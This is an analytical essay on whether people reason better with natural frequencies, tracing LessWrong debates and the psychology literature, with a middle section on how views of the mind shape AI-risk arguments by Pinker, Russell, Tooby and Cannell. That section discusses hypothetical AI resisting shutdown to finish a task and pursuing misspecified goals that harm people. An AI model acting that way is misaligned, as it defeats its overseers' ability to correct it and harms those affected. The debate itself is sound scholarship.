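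Yudkowsky uses counts to teach Bayes' rule, but his explanations of why they help don't require the theory that the mind evolved to work with them. He suggests that "1 out of 100 women" probably helps because it encourages people to picture actual women. Natural frequencies help further because they already contain the prior probability. For example, someone who opens 100 plastic eggs might find that 40 contain pearls and 60 are empty, with 12 blue eggs in the first group and 6 in the second. That person has seen twice as many blue eggs with pearls as without. This reasoning resembles Cosmides and Tooby's argument about remembering hunts, but Yudkowsky draws no conclusion from it about how the mind evolved.

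He does think a good explanation should suit the brain's innate abilities, but he appeals to a different one. Drawing on Stanislas Dehaene's *The Number Sense*, he suggests that people have an innate sense of quantity connected with their sense of space, so he asks readers to picture evidence sliding a probability along a line.

The success of natural frequencies did not make Yudkowsky more optimistic about human reasoning either. He says that when about half of people get the right answer, it is a big improvement, but not enough for doctors with real patients. He tells readers to pay more attention to base rates to compensate for "our built-in inadequacies", and recommends Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's 1982 collection as a catalogue of "blatant searing hideous gaping errors". He accepted that counts help people reason but kept the view of human judgment that Cosmides and Tooby disputed.

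### Arguments over Linda

Yudkowsky had posted the chapter's section on Linda to a mailing list before the book came out. Loosemore (2006) challenged it there in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*. In his reply, Yudkowsky described his own claims as "the mainstream conclusions of an experimental science". He suggested reading the 1982 collection first, then its 2002 successor, *Heuristics and Biases*.

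Loosemore had just tried the dice problem and picked the longer sequence, and attributed the choice to not noticing that the first was shorter. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's view that people make the error when they overlook that one possibility includes another.

In their introduction to *Heuristics and Biases*, Yudkowsky's second recommendation, Thomas Gilovich and Dale Griffin name Cosmides and Tooby's 1996 paper among the works that call single-event probabilities unnatural. They answer that frequencies sometimes improve judgment, sometimes worsen it and often make little difference, and that Kahneman and Tversky's explanation accounts for all three results. Yudkowsky cites several other chapters from the book in his own chapter, so he had probably come across the frequentist hypothesis in a summary by its opponents.

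In 2007, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in blog essays that later moved to LessWrong. *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment about Bill, an unimaginative man. Most students thought Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. Yudkowsky again explains the conjunction rule with counts, this time of 100,000 people who fit Bill's description. The essay cites only two works, both by Tversky and Kahneman.

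In a comment under the essay titled *Reasoning with frequencies vs. reasoning with probabilities*, a reader called Catapult supplied the missing hypothesis, which he or she credited to Gigerenzer: people reason better with frequencies because the ancestral environment offered no other kind of data. Catapult reported that only 13% of people committed the fallacy in Gigerenzer's version, and rewrote the question about Bill to ask how many of 200 such people belong to each group. Another reader also liked the new wording, but because it left less room to misread the question.

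Yudkowsky defended the standard interpretation at length in a sequel, *Conjunction Controversy*, on September 20, 2007. Its central evidence, which Collins quotes in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, was a correlation of 0.99 between ratings of resemblance and ratings of probability. The correlation came from the kind of test that Kahneman and Tversky had cited against Gigerenzer. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers had "nearly absolutely nailed down" the standard interpretation.

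The correlation is strong evidence that people judge by resemblance when asked for a probability. Cosmides and Tooby can accept this, because they expect people to have trouble with that question. To test their hypothesis, researchers have to ask people for a frequency instead.

The post's lesson, as summarized in a LessWrong rerun, is that readers who think of another way to interpret a famous experiment should ask how researchers ruled it out, instead of assuming nobody had thought of it. This is good advice, and it also applies to people who accept the standard interpretation. They should ask how researchers know the errors would remain if the question came in a form the mind handles better.

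One commenter on Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Controversy* complains that misreading the question is no excuse, because people who misread real life in the same way "still lose the bet". Another accepts the experiments but thinks it equally important to find out why the bias exists, since knowing the cause would make it easier to teach people to avoid it. Readers could also cite the post to settle the matter. When someone on LessWrong asked for critiques of the heuristics and biases tradition, one reader pointed to experiments by Daniel Osherson and his associates that support the conjunction fallacy, and another added a link to the post.

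### A post for the hypothesis and its retraction

On July 14, 2010, one of these readers, a contributor named Matt, posted the most direct defense of the frequentist hypothesis on LessWrong. He called it *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, a joke at the expense of a community that admired Bayesian reasoning. He argued that people are "natural frequentists", who store information about chance as counts and make mistakes when they receive it in another form.

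He supported this with three cases in which counts had greatly reduced errors: the Linda problem, the disease problem and overconfidence. His figures for the disease problem are Cosmides and Tooby's, but he took them from a 1993 publication by Gigerenzer, whom he credited.

Matt compared probabilities and frequencies to Roman and ordinary numerals, which can express the same quantities, though long division is much harder with Roman numerals. He also made two arguments that did not depend on these experiments. The first was the point about foraging animals that Cosmides and Tooby had also made. The second was that if the brain links "dog" with "black" each time a person sees a black dog, it could estimate how many dogs are black by comparing those links with the ones between "dog" and other colors. This assumes that the brain keeps a separate link for every dog. If each new case only strengthened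 a single connection, the brain would be storing something closer to a degree of confidence.

He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay on Bayes' rule teaches with frequencies, and thought the hypothesis should not surprise anyone who had learned the rule that way. But it would explain the essay's success equally well if counts merely made it easier to see which groups contain which.

Several readers agreed from personal experience, including one who could follow difficult probability problems only after translating them into frequencies. Others objected. One wrote that real problems "come at you the way they do", so people need pencil and paper whatever form suits their minds. Another thought the frequency version simply put the numbers in a form closer to the question. A third asked how frequencies could explain other biases, such as anchoring. Matt had not claimed to explain every bias,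 but he had written as if the three cases undermined the whole heuristics-and-biases program.

A reader called Unnamed then quoted the passage from Gilovich and Griffin's introduction. Matt followed the references and read, among other things, the joint experiments by Mellers and colleagues and a study by Tentori, Bonini and Osherson. He publicly retracted his view, writing, "Mea culpa. We aren't natural frequentists." He now thought, as Kahneman had argued, that when frequency wording helps, it does so by drawing attention to how one group contains another. He added that the issue was not completely settled, and put a note on the post saying he no longer held its view.

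To his credit, he looked for evidence against his own post and reported what he found. But the studies he described all used the Linda problem or similar ones, and none tested the disease problem, on which Cosmides and Tooby had based their case. His reading gave him good reason to stop claiming that stating problems in frequencies eliminates the conjunction fallacy, but much less reason to reject the idea that people have a mechanism for learning from counts of events.

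### The 1996 paper in an open thread

In an open thread in September 2011, LessWrong readers discussed Cosmides and Tooby's paper itself. One hoped somebody could make a plausible case for its conclusion, which seemed "ridiculous". This reader objected that people succeed only when experimenters give them a very simple problem in counts, ask for a count, and lead them through it with questions and pictures. Another had gone through the experiments one by one and thought the problems were worded so that the difficult part was already done and students only had to copy the numbers into place.

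These criticisms apply to the condition in which students colored in a grid, but not to the main result. When students had only the counts, with no pictures or guiding questions, an average of 76% still solved the problem. The complaint about copying numbers is stronger, because Lindberg had found that the advantage of counts disappeared when the arithmetic was equally hard in both formats.

A third reader defended the paper, saying that Cosmides and Tooby wanted to reopen the question of which mechanisms people use to reason about chance, and to argue that people are somewhat more rational than Kahneman and Tversky had suggested. In this reader's view, they would agree that people do badly with statistics in the abstract, and were claiming only that people do well with problems in a particular form. The reader advised critics to look for the strongest version of a claim before calling it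 ridiculous.

This account fairly describes the paper's caution but makes the claim a little too modest. The defender left open whether some evolved mechanism works on frequencies, though that proposal goes further beyond the test scores than any other part of the theory.

### Which standard of rationality

Other LessWrong debates were about what should count as good reasoning. In one exchange, which refers to work from 2012, a reader observed that the site tended to side with the heuristics-and-biases program, but was more persuaded by the philosophers Richard Samuels and Stephen Stich, and by Steven Pinker, whose *How the Mind Works* draws on Cosmides and Tooby. As the reader presented it, Pinker argues that general rules of reasoning suit situations where people know very little, and that people who know more can often do better by using that knowledge. For example, expecting a run of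 one outcome to end is a mistake at a roulette wheel, where each spin is independent, but many events outside a casino are not independent.

The replier distinguished three kinds of theory. A normative theory sets the standard for a good judgment, a descriptive theory describes how people actually judge, and a prescriptive theory provides methods for bringing people closer to the standard. Using a shortcut can be good advice for someone with little time or information, even if the answer falls short of the ideal. The replier thought Pinker and Gigerenzer had both missed this distinction.

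The distinction helps answer the argument that a shortcut must be rational because it usually works. It has little force against the 1996 paper, because Cosmides and Tooby used Bayes' rule to decide which answers were correct. They applied the same standard to the disease problem as LessWrong writers did, but disagreed with those writers' usual view of how well people could meet it.

*The Rationality Wars*, a later LessWrong post, sides with Tversky and Kahneman. It mentions Gigerenzer "and other psychologists" but not Cosmides or Tooby. Its main argument, taken from the psychologist Keith Stanovich, is that if some intelligent people consistently avoid the conjunction fallacy and similar errors, the standard answer is probably right and not just a convention among psychologists. This reasonably supports the standard answer, but it doesn't show whether people who make these errors would do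 better if the problems were stated as counts.

The post does accept that some supposed biases may be sound reasoning. In one study, experimenters asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent!" Those who agreed thought that 63.5% of other students would too, while those who refused put the figure at 23.3%. Psychologists had treated this as a tendency to think one's own choices are typical, but a student's own choice is also evidence about other students. Someone with no idea of the percentage should estimate two thirds after learning that one person agreed, or one third after learning that one person refused. Both groups' estimates were fairly close to these figures.

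*The Rationality Wars* calls the belief that people are "massively flawed" something of an intellectual cornerstone of the LessWrong community. It argues that this belief is in one way more hopeful, because people who reason badly can improve, while people who already reason well have little left to gain. That does not follow on Cosmides and Tooby's account, because if the mind handles counts well and percentages badly, people can reason better by changing how they present information, without first improving their minds.

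A commenter under the post compared the defenders of human rationality to a chipmaker with a faulty processor. Some Pentium chips got certain division problems wrong because of errors in a built-in table. The commenter imagined the company insisting that the chip worked exactly as its engineers had made it and that the customer had brought it the wrong problems. Another reader objected that the chip had a written specification, whereas rationality has no such objective standard. The fault Cosmides and Tooby had in mind was more like that of a chip that divides correctly but accepts numbers in only one format.

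The same disagreement came up in the comments on another LessWrong post, about the ecological rationality of old fallacies. A reader agreed that evolution had shaped human biases but argued that what helps someone survive does not always lead them to the truth. Agreeing with the majority of a tribe could win allies even when the majority was wrong, and people lied to and exploited one another in the ancestral environment too. This is a good objection to treating every bias as a sensible rule, but it is weaker for counting hunts, because a hunter who misjudged the north canyon would come home without food.

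One of the post's writers replied that the full text made much the same points. In this writer's view, many fallacies are rules of inference that work well in a fairly stable environment but break down when people face new and complex problems. On this view, presenting probabilities as frequencies is a kind of interface designed to suit the mind as it is.

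## Authors who accept both claims and authors who reject both

Yudkowsky adopted Tooby and Cosmides's claim about goals but not their claim about frequencies. Tooby himself and the psychologist Steven Pinker accept both claims, and neither expects AI to turn on people. Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong contributor, rejects the idea that the mind consists of evolved special-purpose programs. He expects humanlike AI fairly soon and thinks people should prepare for it carefully. Three authors are too few to show that a theory of the mind causes a view about AI, but readers can check their arguments to see which conclusions depend on the theory.

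### Pinker on the drive to dominate

In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Pinker describes the theory as combining three ideas: the mind is a computational system, natural selection explains the signs of design in living things, and the mind consists of specialized faculties. He adopts Cosmides and Tooby's idea of ecological rationality in the chapter on reasoning in *How the Mind Works* and returns to it in *Rationality* (2021).

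Pinker had already applied the theory to robots in *How the Mind Works*. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics order a robot to protect itself, and Pinker thinks Asimov was right that a complex machine would not do so automatically. Many of the most intelligent machines of the 1990s were cruise missiles and smart bombs, which destroy themselves. But Asimov also forbade robots to harm people, and Pinker asks why a robot would want to. He writes that malevolence "does not come free with computation but has to be programmed in".

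Pinker returned to the subject when the website Edge asked contributors about machines that think. The question mentioned existential risk, and nearly 200 people answered, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. He argued that humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because natural selection made them compete for mates and resources, and that an engineer who builds an intelligent machine has no reason to add that desire. He thought it telling that few people who fear AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel argued similarly in the same collection, in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than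 Harm* (2015), that self-interest belongs to things that want to reproduce and that computers don't mind being switched off.

Yudkowsky does not think that intelligence brings ambition with it, though Pinker's point about dominance is a good answer to anyone who does. Yudkowsky had already used the bug-eyed alien on the magazine cover to warn against attributing human desires to other minds, and Pinker applies the same warning to dominance.

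Pinker also wrote in 1997 that "kinder, gentler motives" are as hard to engineer as aggression. If so, a machine will be kind only if its makers manage to make it so. Yudkowsky starts from nearly the same premise, but he stresses that a machine would have no reason to spare people, whereas Pinker stresses that it would have no reason to attack them.

### Harm without a drive to dominate

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, debated Pinker on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020). In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a system an objective and it looks for the best way to achieve it. Russell worried that if the objective leaves out something people care about, a very capable system may sacrifice that thing, even if it doesn't want power. A machine told only to cure cancer might induce tumors in people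 to run more experiments.

Pinker called such scenarios self-refuting because they require designers clever enough to build an extraordinarily powerful machine but foolish enough to give it one vague goal and control of the planet without testing it. He pointed out that even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. He also said that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent.

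Russell replied that adding goals does not remove the problem. However many goals a system has, they combine into a ranking of possible futures, and that ranking has to match what people want even for actions nobody has thought of. He also complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish".

Russell has the stronger argument in this exchange, partly because Pinker himself distinguishes being smart from wanting something. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker discusses an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain a dam's water level. He answers that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence. But a system could fully understand that its operators wanted the town to survive and still give the town no weight, because whether it acts on their wish depends on its goals.

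Pinker is more persuasive about testing. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century, because engineers and governments learned from accidents and changed their designs. If a badly chosen goal shows up while a system is still weak, its developers can correct it in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that every such fault will show up in time. This disagreement is about engineering, and the theory that the mind evolved from specialized parts does not settle it.

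Some AI risk writers also argue that a system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. Pinker replied that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because selection favored the survival of its colony. These examples show that complex systems need not protect themselves at all costs, but they don't refute the argument about goals, because a phone makes no plans and the bee's death serves the colony. A system that plans ahead might resist being switched off only when that would leave its task unfinished.

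### Whether general intelligence makes sense

Specialized faculties matter more to Pinker's other argument, that people who fear AI misunderstand intelligence. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People can find food and charm mates, while computers can simulate the climate. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when AI will exceed human intelligence in general. In a contribution to *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Engineers can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but these work in different ways, not through a single "superpower".

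Aaronson replied that someone in the nineteenth century could have said the same about the computer. They could have dismissed a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations as a list of unrelated wishes, yet computers now do all of these things. He added that the width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy had restricted the size of the human brain, so there was little reason to think the brain was close to the best that physics allows.

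Russell conceded that there is no single scale of intelligence. He said that chimpanzees are better than people at remembering strings of digits. But he thought this offered little comfort, because chimpanzees still have no chance in a contest with humans. To be dangerous, a system only has to be better than people at enough of the things that decide who gets their way.

### Tooby on motives and the iron law

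Tooby (2015) also answered the Edge question, arguing in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that any mental program that is good at one kind of problem "makes you stupid about others". The world is far more complicated than any brain, so evolution produced shortcuts that ignore most of the available information but work very well on particular problems. A shortcut for judging facial expressions is no use for predicting how objects will fall.

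Tooby calls specialized programs "idiot savants" and thinks intelligence grows when more of them work together. This requires a mechanism for exchanging information and determining which program is in control. He found how badly programs can conflict when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and his terror of falling interfered with his need to climb to safety. He concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence and that adding more neurons or transistors will not produce one.

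The law rests on a sound idea, that a method that learns quickly has to make assumptions, and assumptions that help with some problems will mislead it on others. But one method could still do well on most of the problems people care about. AI developers have since built systems that write software, translate languages and prove theorems, largely by training larger general-purpose networks on more data, an approach Tooby rejected. He could answer that a trained network contains many specialized programs. It may, but one training process produced them, without engineers having to design and connect each one.

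Tooby concluded that the foreseeable danger came from people, who were acquiring better technology for winning conflicts by destruction. He argued that animals are dangerous because they have motives connected to a broad picture of the world and can act on them in many ways, whereas the AI systems of 2015 had at most trivial motives and could do only a few things, such as run refineries or turn a furnace on and off. Like Pinker, he thought people were projecting "primate dominance dramas" onto AI.

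But Tooby wrote that turning AI systems into motivated agents able to act on their desires "would be insane". His reassurance depended on developers not doing this, and they now build agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Whether these systems have motives in Tooby's sense is open to argument, but nobody can still dismiss the danger by saying that AI only controls furnaces. His view of the mind led him to expect slow progress toward general AI, but it gave him no reason to think that a capable AI with motives of its own would be harmless.

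### Cannell's universal learner

Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, starts from the opposite view of the brain. He argues that evolution supplied a general learning method, a reward system, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. In his account, people learn everything else important, including how to recognize faces, use language and plan. The brain looks like a collection of specialized parts, he says, because its regions receive different information.

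Cannell's best evidence comes from a study published in 2000, in which researchers redirected nerve fibers from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though less well than usual. Cannell also cites blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks and process those echoes largely with brain regions that normally serve vision. He further argues that the genome is too small to specify many complicated mental programs in detail.

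Cannell says LessWrong drew its view of the mind from both the heuristics-and-biases literature and the work of Cosmides and Tooby. He treats the two as allies, overlooking that they were opponents in the dispute over frequencies. His own theory explains biases differently from both. It holds that people learn nearly all their ways of thinking, so most errors of judgment are signs of something they have not had the time or motivation to learn. On that account, students who solve the disease problem with counts may simply have had more practice at counting.

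A critic in the comments pointed out that specialized regions lie in much the same places in different people, that damage to one region can leave someone permanently unable to recognize faces, and that many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. Cannell replied that damage to a region would also destroy whatever it had learned, so this evidence fits both theories. He accepted that small, short-lived animals rely more on innate circuits, because they have less time to learn. He found the evidence from the rewired ferrets and from people who navigate by echoes decisive, at least about the cortex. That evidence does show that cortical regions are much more flexible than a strict theory of innate modules would allow. But the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, possibly because visual cortex has some innate preparation for vision.

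### What Cannell concludes about AI

Cannell's view of the brain leads him to expect AI much like people. If a general learner becomes whatever its experience makes it, an AI trained on much the same information as humans could have a similar mind. Humanlike AI might also be close, since engineers would not have to design each faculty separately. He still saw a safety problem, and proposed raising AI systems in simulated worlds without computers, where they would not know they were in a simulation. Only the successful designs would move on to more realistic worlds. He acknowledged that researchers would also have to learn how to teach an AI good values.

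He does not reject evolved goals altogether. In his account, infants are born with basic taste detectors and simple preferences, which experience turns into an adult's liking for coffee or beer. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's example of sugar.

Cannell does reject what AI risk writers infer from such examples. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that humans are a spectacular success by the evolutionary standard of how many copies of their genes exist. He estimates that number at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually made a species stop propagating its genes, he would expect to find the ruins of other civilizations whose builders stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent.

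Several readers objected that selection favors a gene's relative frequency, not its total number of copies. Suppose a gene helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. It will spread through the species even if the population shrinks toward extinction. Measured by relative frequency, people who knowingly choose to have few children are failing to do what selection favors. Cannell answered that humans have done well by any reasonable measure and that the choice of measure makes no difference to his argument.

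The readers are right about how selection works, but Cannell's main point survives in a weaker form. A mind can pursue goals other than the one it was selected for and still produce a great deal of what the selection process favored. But Soares worries that the gap between what a mind pursues and what selection favored widens as a species or an AI gains power over its surroundings, and past population growth does not show what people will do with more power. Humans are also the only known species to have developed advanced technology, and a single case is weak evidence for both Cannell's optimism and predictions of disaster.

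### The argument over Yudkowsky's foundations

In the comments on the LessWrong post *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), Cannell used his view of the brain to criticize Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008. He thought they were well written but rested on assumptions that the success of neural networks had undermined. He cited passages in which Yudkowsky quotes or discusses Tooby and Cosmides, and argued that their picture of the mind had led Yudkowsky to see the brain as a mess of evolved mechanisms, to distrust neural networks, and to believe that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

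Another reader asked which passage in the essays was wrong as a result, and objected that nothing Cannell had said contradicted the essay he cited, on adaptation-executers. Cannell replied that he was tracing an influence on Yudkowsky's general outlook, not trying to refute a particular statement. The reader answered that Cannell should find the claims this influence had made wrong and refute those directly.

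Cannell was right about the influence, at least on Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, which used Tooby and Cosmides to criticize the search for one simple process behind intelligence. But the reader's objection holds for the essay on taste buds, because chocolate still tastes good to people who have eaten too much, whether face recognition is innate or learned.

Cannell's argument is stronger against the claim that an AI's mind is likely to be very unlike a human one. If training on human experience tends to produce humanlike minds, that claim is wrong for the systems developers build. Those systems could still be unsafe, because humanlike minds can be cruel or ambitious.

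### What learning systems show about brains

The success of general training methods removes one argument for innate mental programs, the claim that no general learner could acquire such a wide range of abilities.

It does not show that children acquire them in the same way. In 2015, the critic of Cannell's essay noted that image-recognition networks used techniques with no clear counterpart in the brain, and that translation systems needed millions of sentence pairs and still performed worse than people. Networks have improved greatly since then, but they still learn language from far more words than any child hears. Children may need fewer because they have a better learning method, useful innate assumptions, or both.

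Language models also learn from what people have written. If evolution gave people special ways of reasoning about chance or other people's intentions, their writing will reflect this reasoning, and a network could pick up the results without having the same mechanisms. The network's success therefore cannot show that the people who wrote the text learned everything from scratch.

A position between the two theories is also possible. A brain could use much the same learning method throughout while evolution determined what each region attends to and which outcomes feel rewarding. Such a brain might easily learn to keep count of hunts or rainy days without being born with a complete program for it. To find out how much of that ability is innate, researchers would have to study infants and animals that have never been taught to count.

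## Whether frequencies or visible set relations make the problems easier

Researchers on both sides of the dispute now accept that people solve more Bayesian word problems when the information is given as natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs describe a general consensus on this in a 2017 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, which Jacobs (2021) reprinted in a doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Information*. Researchers still disagree about whether the improvement comes from an evolved mechanism, as Cosmides and Tooby argue, or just from having less arithmetic to do and seeing which groups contain which.

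### How natural frequencies shorten the calculation

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Of those 10, 8 had a telltale symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 people without the disease. A new patient arrives with the symptom. To judge how likely he is to have the disease, she needs only two of these numbers:

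8 / (8 + 95) = 8/103 ≈ 7.8%

A medical student who reads the same facts as percentages learns that 1% of people have the disease, that 80% of sick people have the symptom, and that 9.6% of healthy people have it too. The student has to work out the size of the two groups before comparing them:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) ≈ 7.8%

The physician, who has counts of past cases, does one addition and one division with whole numbers. The student, who has percentages, must first do a subtraction and two multiplications, then add and divide decimals. Ignoring the base rate is a serious mistake for the student but harmless for the physician, whose counts already include it. Base-rate neglect could therefore be a habit that works with cases people have seen but fails with percentages.

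Gigerenzer and Hoffrage share Cosmides and Tooby's evolutionary idea that people's methods of reasoning about chance are tuned to the frequencies they experience. But the predictions Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested all follow from how much calculation each format requires. Frequencies would shorten the calculation even for people who had evolved no such methods, so the experiments test whether simpler arithmetic helps without settling whether people evolved to reason with frequencies.

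In their first study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg two versions of each of 15 problems, in different weeks. None of the students knew Bayes' rule. A solution counted as Bayesian only if the number was exactly right and the student's written working showed a suitable method. By this standard, students solved 46% of the problems when the information was given as natural frequencies and 16% when it was given as percentages.

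Other versions gave only the two figures needed for the final step. In the breast cancer problem, the count version gave the figures as 103 of every 1,000 women who test positive and 8 of every 1,000 who have cancer and test positive. The percentage version gave them as 10.3% and 0.8%. Both require a single division, but students solved 50% of these shorter problems when given counts and 28% when given percentages.

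Removing steps helped people who were given percentages, as expected if arithmetic was part of the difficulty, but a gap of 22 points remained. Part of that gap may exist because whole numbers are easier to divide than decimals. The wording of the questions may also matter, since one version asked for the probability that a particular woman had cancer and the other asked how many women in a new sample had it. The mechanism Cosmides and Tooby propose could explain some of the gap, but the experiment cannot show how much.

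In a second study, 15 students at the University of Konstanz each worked on 72 tasks that gave all the information in percentages. Half the tasks described one person's probability, and half described a share of a group, such as "1% of women". Students used a Bayesian method in 66 of the 540 tasks about one person and in 60 of the 540 about a group. Group percentages helped no more than probabilities did, even though a statistician would call "1% of women" a frequency.

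### Counts that start from a new total

The 1996 disease problem uses counts such as "50 out of every 1,000 healthy people", which McDowell and Jacobs call normalized. They group these counts with percentages, which require the same calculation, and point out that Cosmides and Tooby did not test natural frequencies.

The distinction between natural and normalized frequencies separates two theories that readers often treat as one. Normalized counts should help if the mind has a mechanism for frequencies in general, but they should help much less if natural frequencies work by shortening the calculation. The numbers in the 1996 problem made the two kinds of count almost identical, so the 76% success rate with counts is weaker evidence for a general frequency mechanism than it looks.

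Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a shortcut that shows why. When a disease is rare, the test catches nearly every case, and false positives far outnumber true positives, a person can approximate the answer by dividing the base rate by the false positive rate. In the 1996 problem this gives 0.1% / 5%, or 1 in 50, and the correct answer is 1 in 51. In the breast cancer problem it gives about 10% instead of 7.8%. If 20% of people had the disease and the false positive rate were still 5%, the shortcut would give an impossible 400%.

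Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez objected in 2001 that the 1996 scores could include students who had wrongly divided by the number of false positives, much as Lindberg had complained. This shortcut helps explain why so many students got the problem right, but not why they did better with counts, since it works equally well on percentages.

### The nested-sets account

Steven Sloman and colleagues named the nested-sets hypothesis in 2003. It holds that frequencies help only by making the relations between groups clear. If so, a problem about one person should be as easy as a problem about frequencies when its wording makes those relations clear.

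Girotto and Gonzalez tested this by writing problems in "chances". In one of their examples with counts, 4 of 100 people are infected, and 3 of those 4 test positive, as do 12 of the 96 who are not infected, so 3 of the 15 people who test positive are infected. The same problem can be written about a single person, who has 4 chances in 100 of being infected. A positive test goes with 3 of those 4 chances and with 12 of the other 96. This version keeps the numbers and their relations but no longer describes a group of people.

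According to McDowell and Jacobs, people did about as well with chances as with frequencies. This is a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, who expect questions about single events to be harder. Girotto and Gonzalez made a frequency problem harder without changing its format. They replaced the number of uninfected people who test positive with the number who test negative, so readers had to subtract to find the figure they needed. The success rate fell from 53% to 35%.

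Jonathan Evans and colleagues argued in 2000 that natural frequencies help people picture one group inside another. McDowell and Jacobs include a comparison from their work in which 29% of people solved the problem with natural frequencies and 19% with probabilities. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, are 15% to 48% and 8% to 39%, respectively. These estimates are too imprecise to give much support to any explanation.

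Pictures are a stronger test because they can show how groups overlap without changing the numbers. Yamagishi (2003) used a problem in which a machine inspects gemstones. It accepts all the clear stones, rejects all the cracked ones and accepts some of the blurred ones, and the reader has to work out what share of the accepted stones are clear. When the problem gave fractions such as one third and a wheel divided into matching segments, 70% to 81% of people solved it, about the same as with frequencies and the wheel. In other conditions, as few as 12% solved the version with fractions.

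The nested-sets account predicts this result, which shows that people can do very well without frequencies. But pictures also help people who already have natural frequencies. Across studies, McDowell and Jacobs estimate that a picture adds 23 percentage points with natural frequencies and 22 with probabilities. If natural frequencies worked by making the groups fully visible, adding a picture should help little.

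Moro, Bodanza and Freidin (2011) gave people diagrams that showed which groups contained which but not how large the groups were. The diagrams made no significant difference. Most people could identify the relations between groups whichever format they had, but those with natural frequencies still solved the problem more often. Seeing how the groups are related is evidently not enough, because people must also find and combine the right numbers.

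In a 2007 review, Aron Barbey and Sloman combined the nested-sets account with a dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, associative judgment from slower, rule-based reasoning. Not all supporters of the account agreed with this addition. David Mandel, who was sympathetic to the account, called it "an assemblage of hypotheses, empirical findings, and rebuttals" to the idea of a frequentist mind. The complaint is fair, because researchers have no agreed way to measure how clear a set of relations is, and if they call a presentation clear only after it has helped, the account cannot be shown to be wrong.

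### The replies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that their critics had rediscovered natural frequencies under other names. The phrase "8 of the 10 women with cancer" already places one group inside another, and their 1995 formula divides the number in a subgroup by the number in the group that contains it. They also said that people should do well with chances that have this structure, because the calculation is the same as for natural frequencies.

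This defends the argument about arithmetic well, but it gives less support to the argument about evolution, because nobody has ever observed "4 chances in 100" in one person's case. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also have less need for the premise that people evolved to use frequencies when they rely more on the length of the calculation.

Gary Brase, a psychologist who favors the evolutionary approach, tested this more directly in 2008 by comparing natural frequencies with chances that had the same structure and with normalized chances. The structure helped, since people did better with these chances than with normalized ones, but they did best with natural frequencies. For this research, McDowell and Jacobs list success rates of 33% with natural frequencies and about 2% with normalized chances. Brase also found that people who understood chances as frequencies did better, so Girotto and Gonzalez's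 version may have worked because many readers imagined 100 people.

McDowell and Jacobs combined the few studies that compared natural frequencies with chances, and estimated averages of 40% and 19% correct, respectively. Problems about single events thus seem to remain harder even when the numbers match, but the estimates are very uncertain. The confidence intervals run from 16% to 71% for natural frequencies and from 3% to 67% for chances.

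*Now you Bayes, now you don't* (2015) examined whether natural frequencies help with such problems because readers think about frequencies or because they recognize a problem about sets. Two experiments supported only the second explanation. Whether people thought in terms of sets accounted for the difference in performance between chances and natural frequencies, and prompting them to think about sets improved their performance with chances. The prompting is the stronger evidence because the experimenters controlled it. But people might still think of sets most readily when they hear about a number of separate individuals, in which case frequencies would keep a special role.

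In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer reasoned that a mind shaped by evolution to use natural frequencies should process them automatically, whereas working out nested sets should take deliberate analysis. They found that differences in how people think predicted how well they reasoned. The meta-analysis includes a comparison from their work, in which 57% of participants solved the problem with natural frequencies and 20% with probabilities.

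Brase and others reply that researchers can infer little about the underlying mechanism from general ability, since anyone solving a word problem has to read it, choose the relevant facts and do the arithmetic. They are right that a specialized mechanism would still depend on other skills. But Cosmides and Tooby wrote in 2008 that such a mechanism would let some calculations "proceed automatically". If every success also needs deliberate effort, researchers need other evidence that the automatic part exists.

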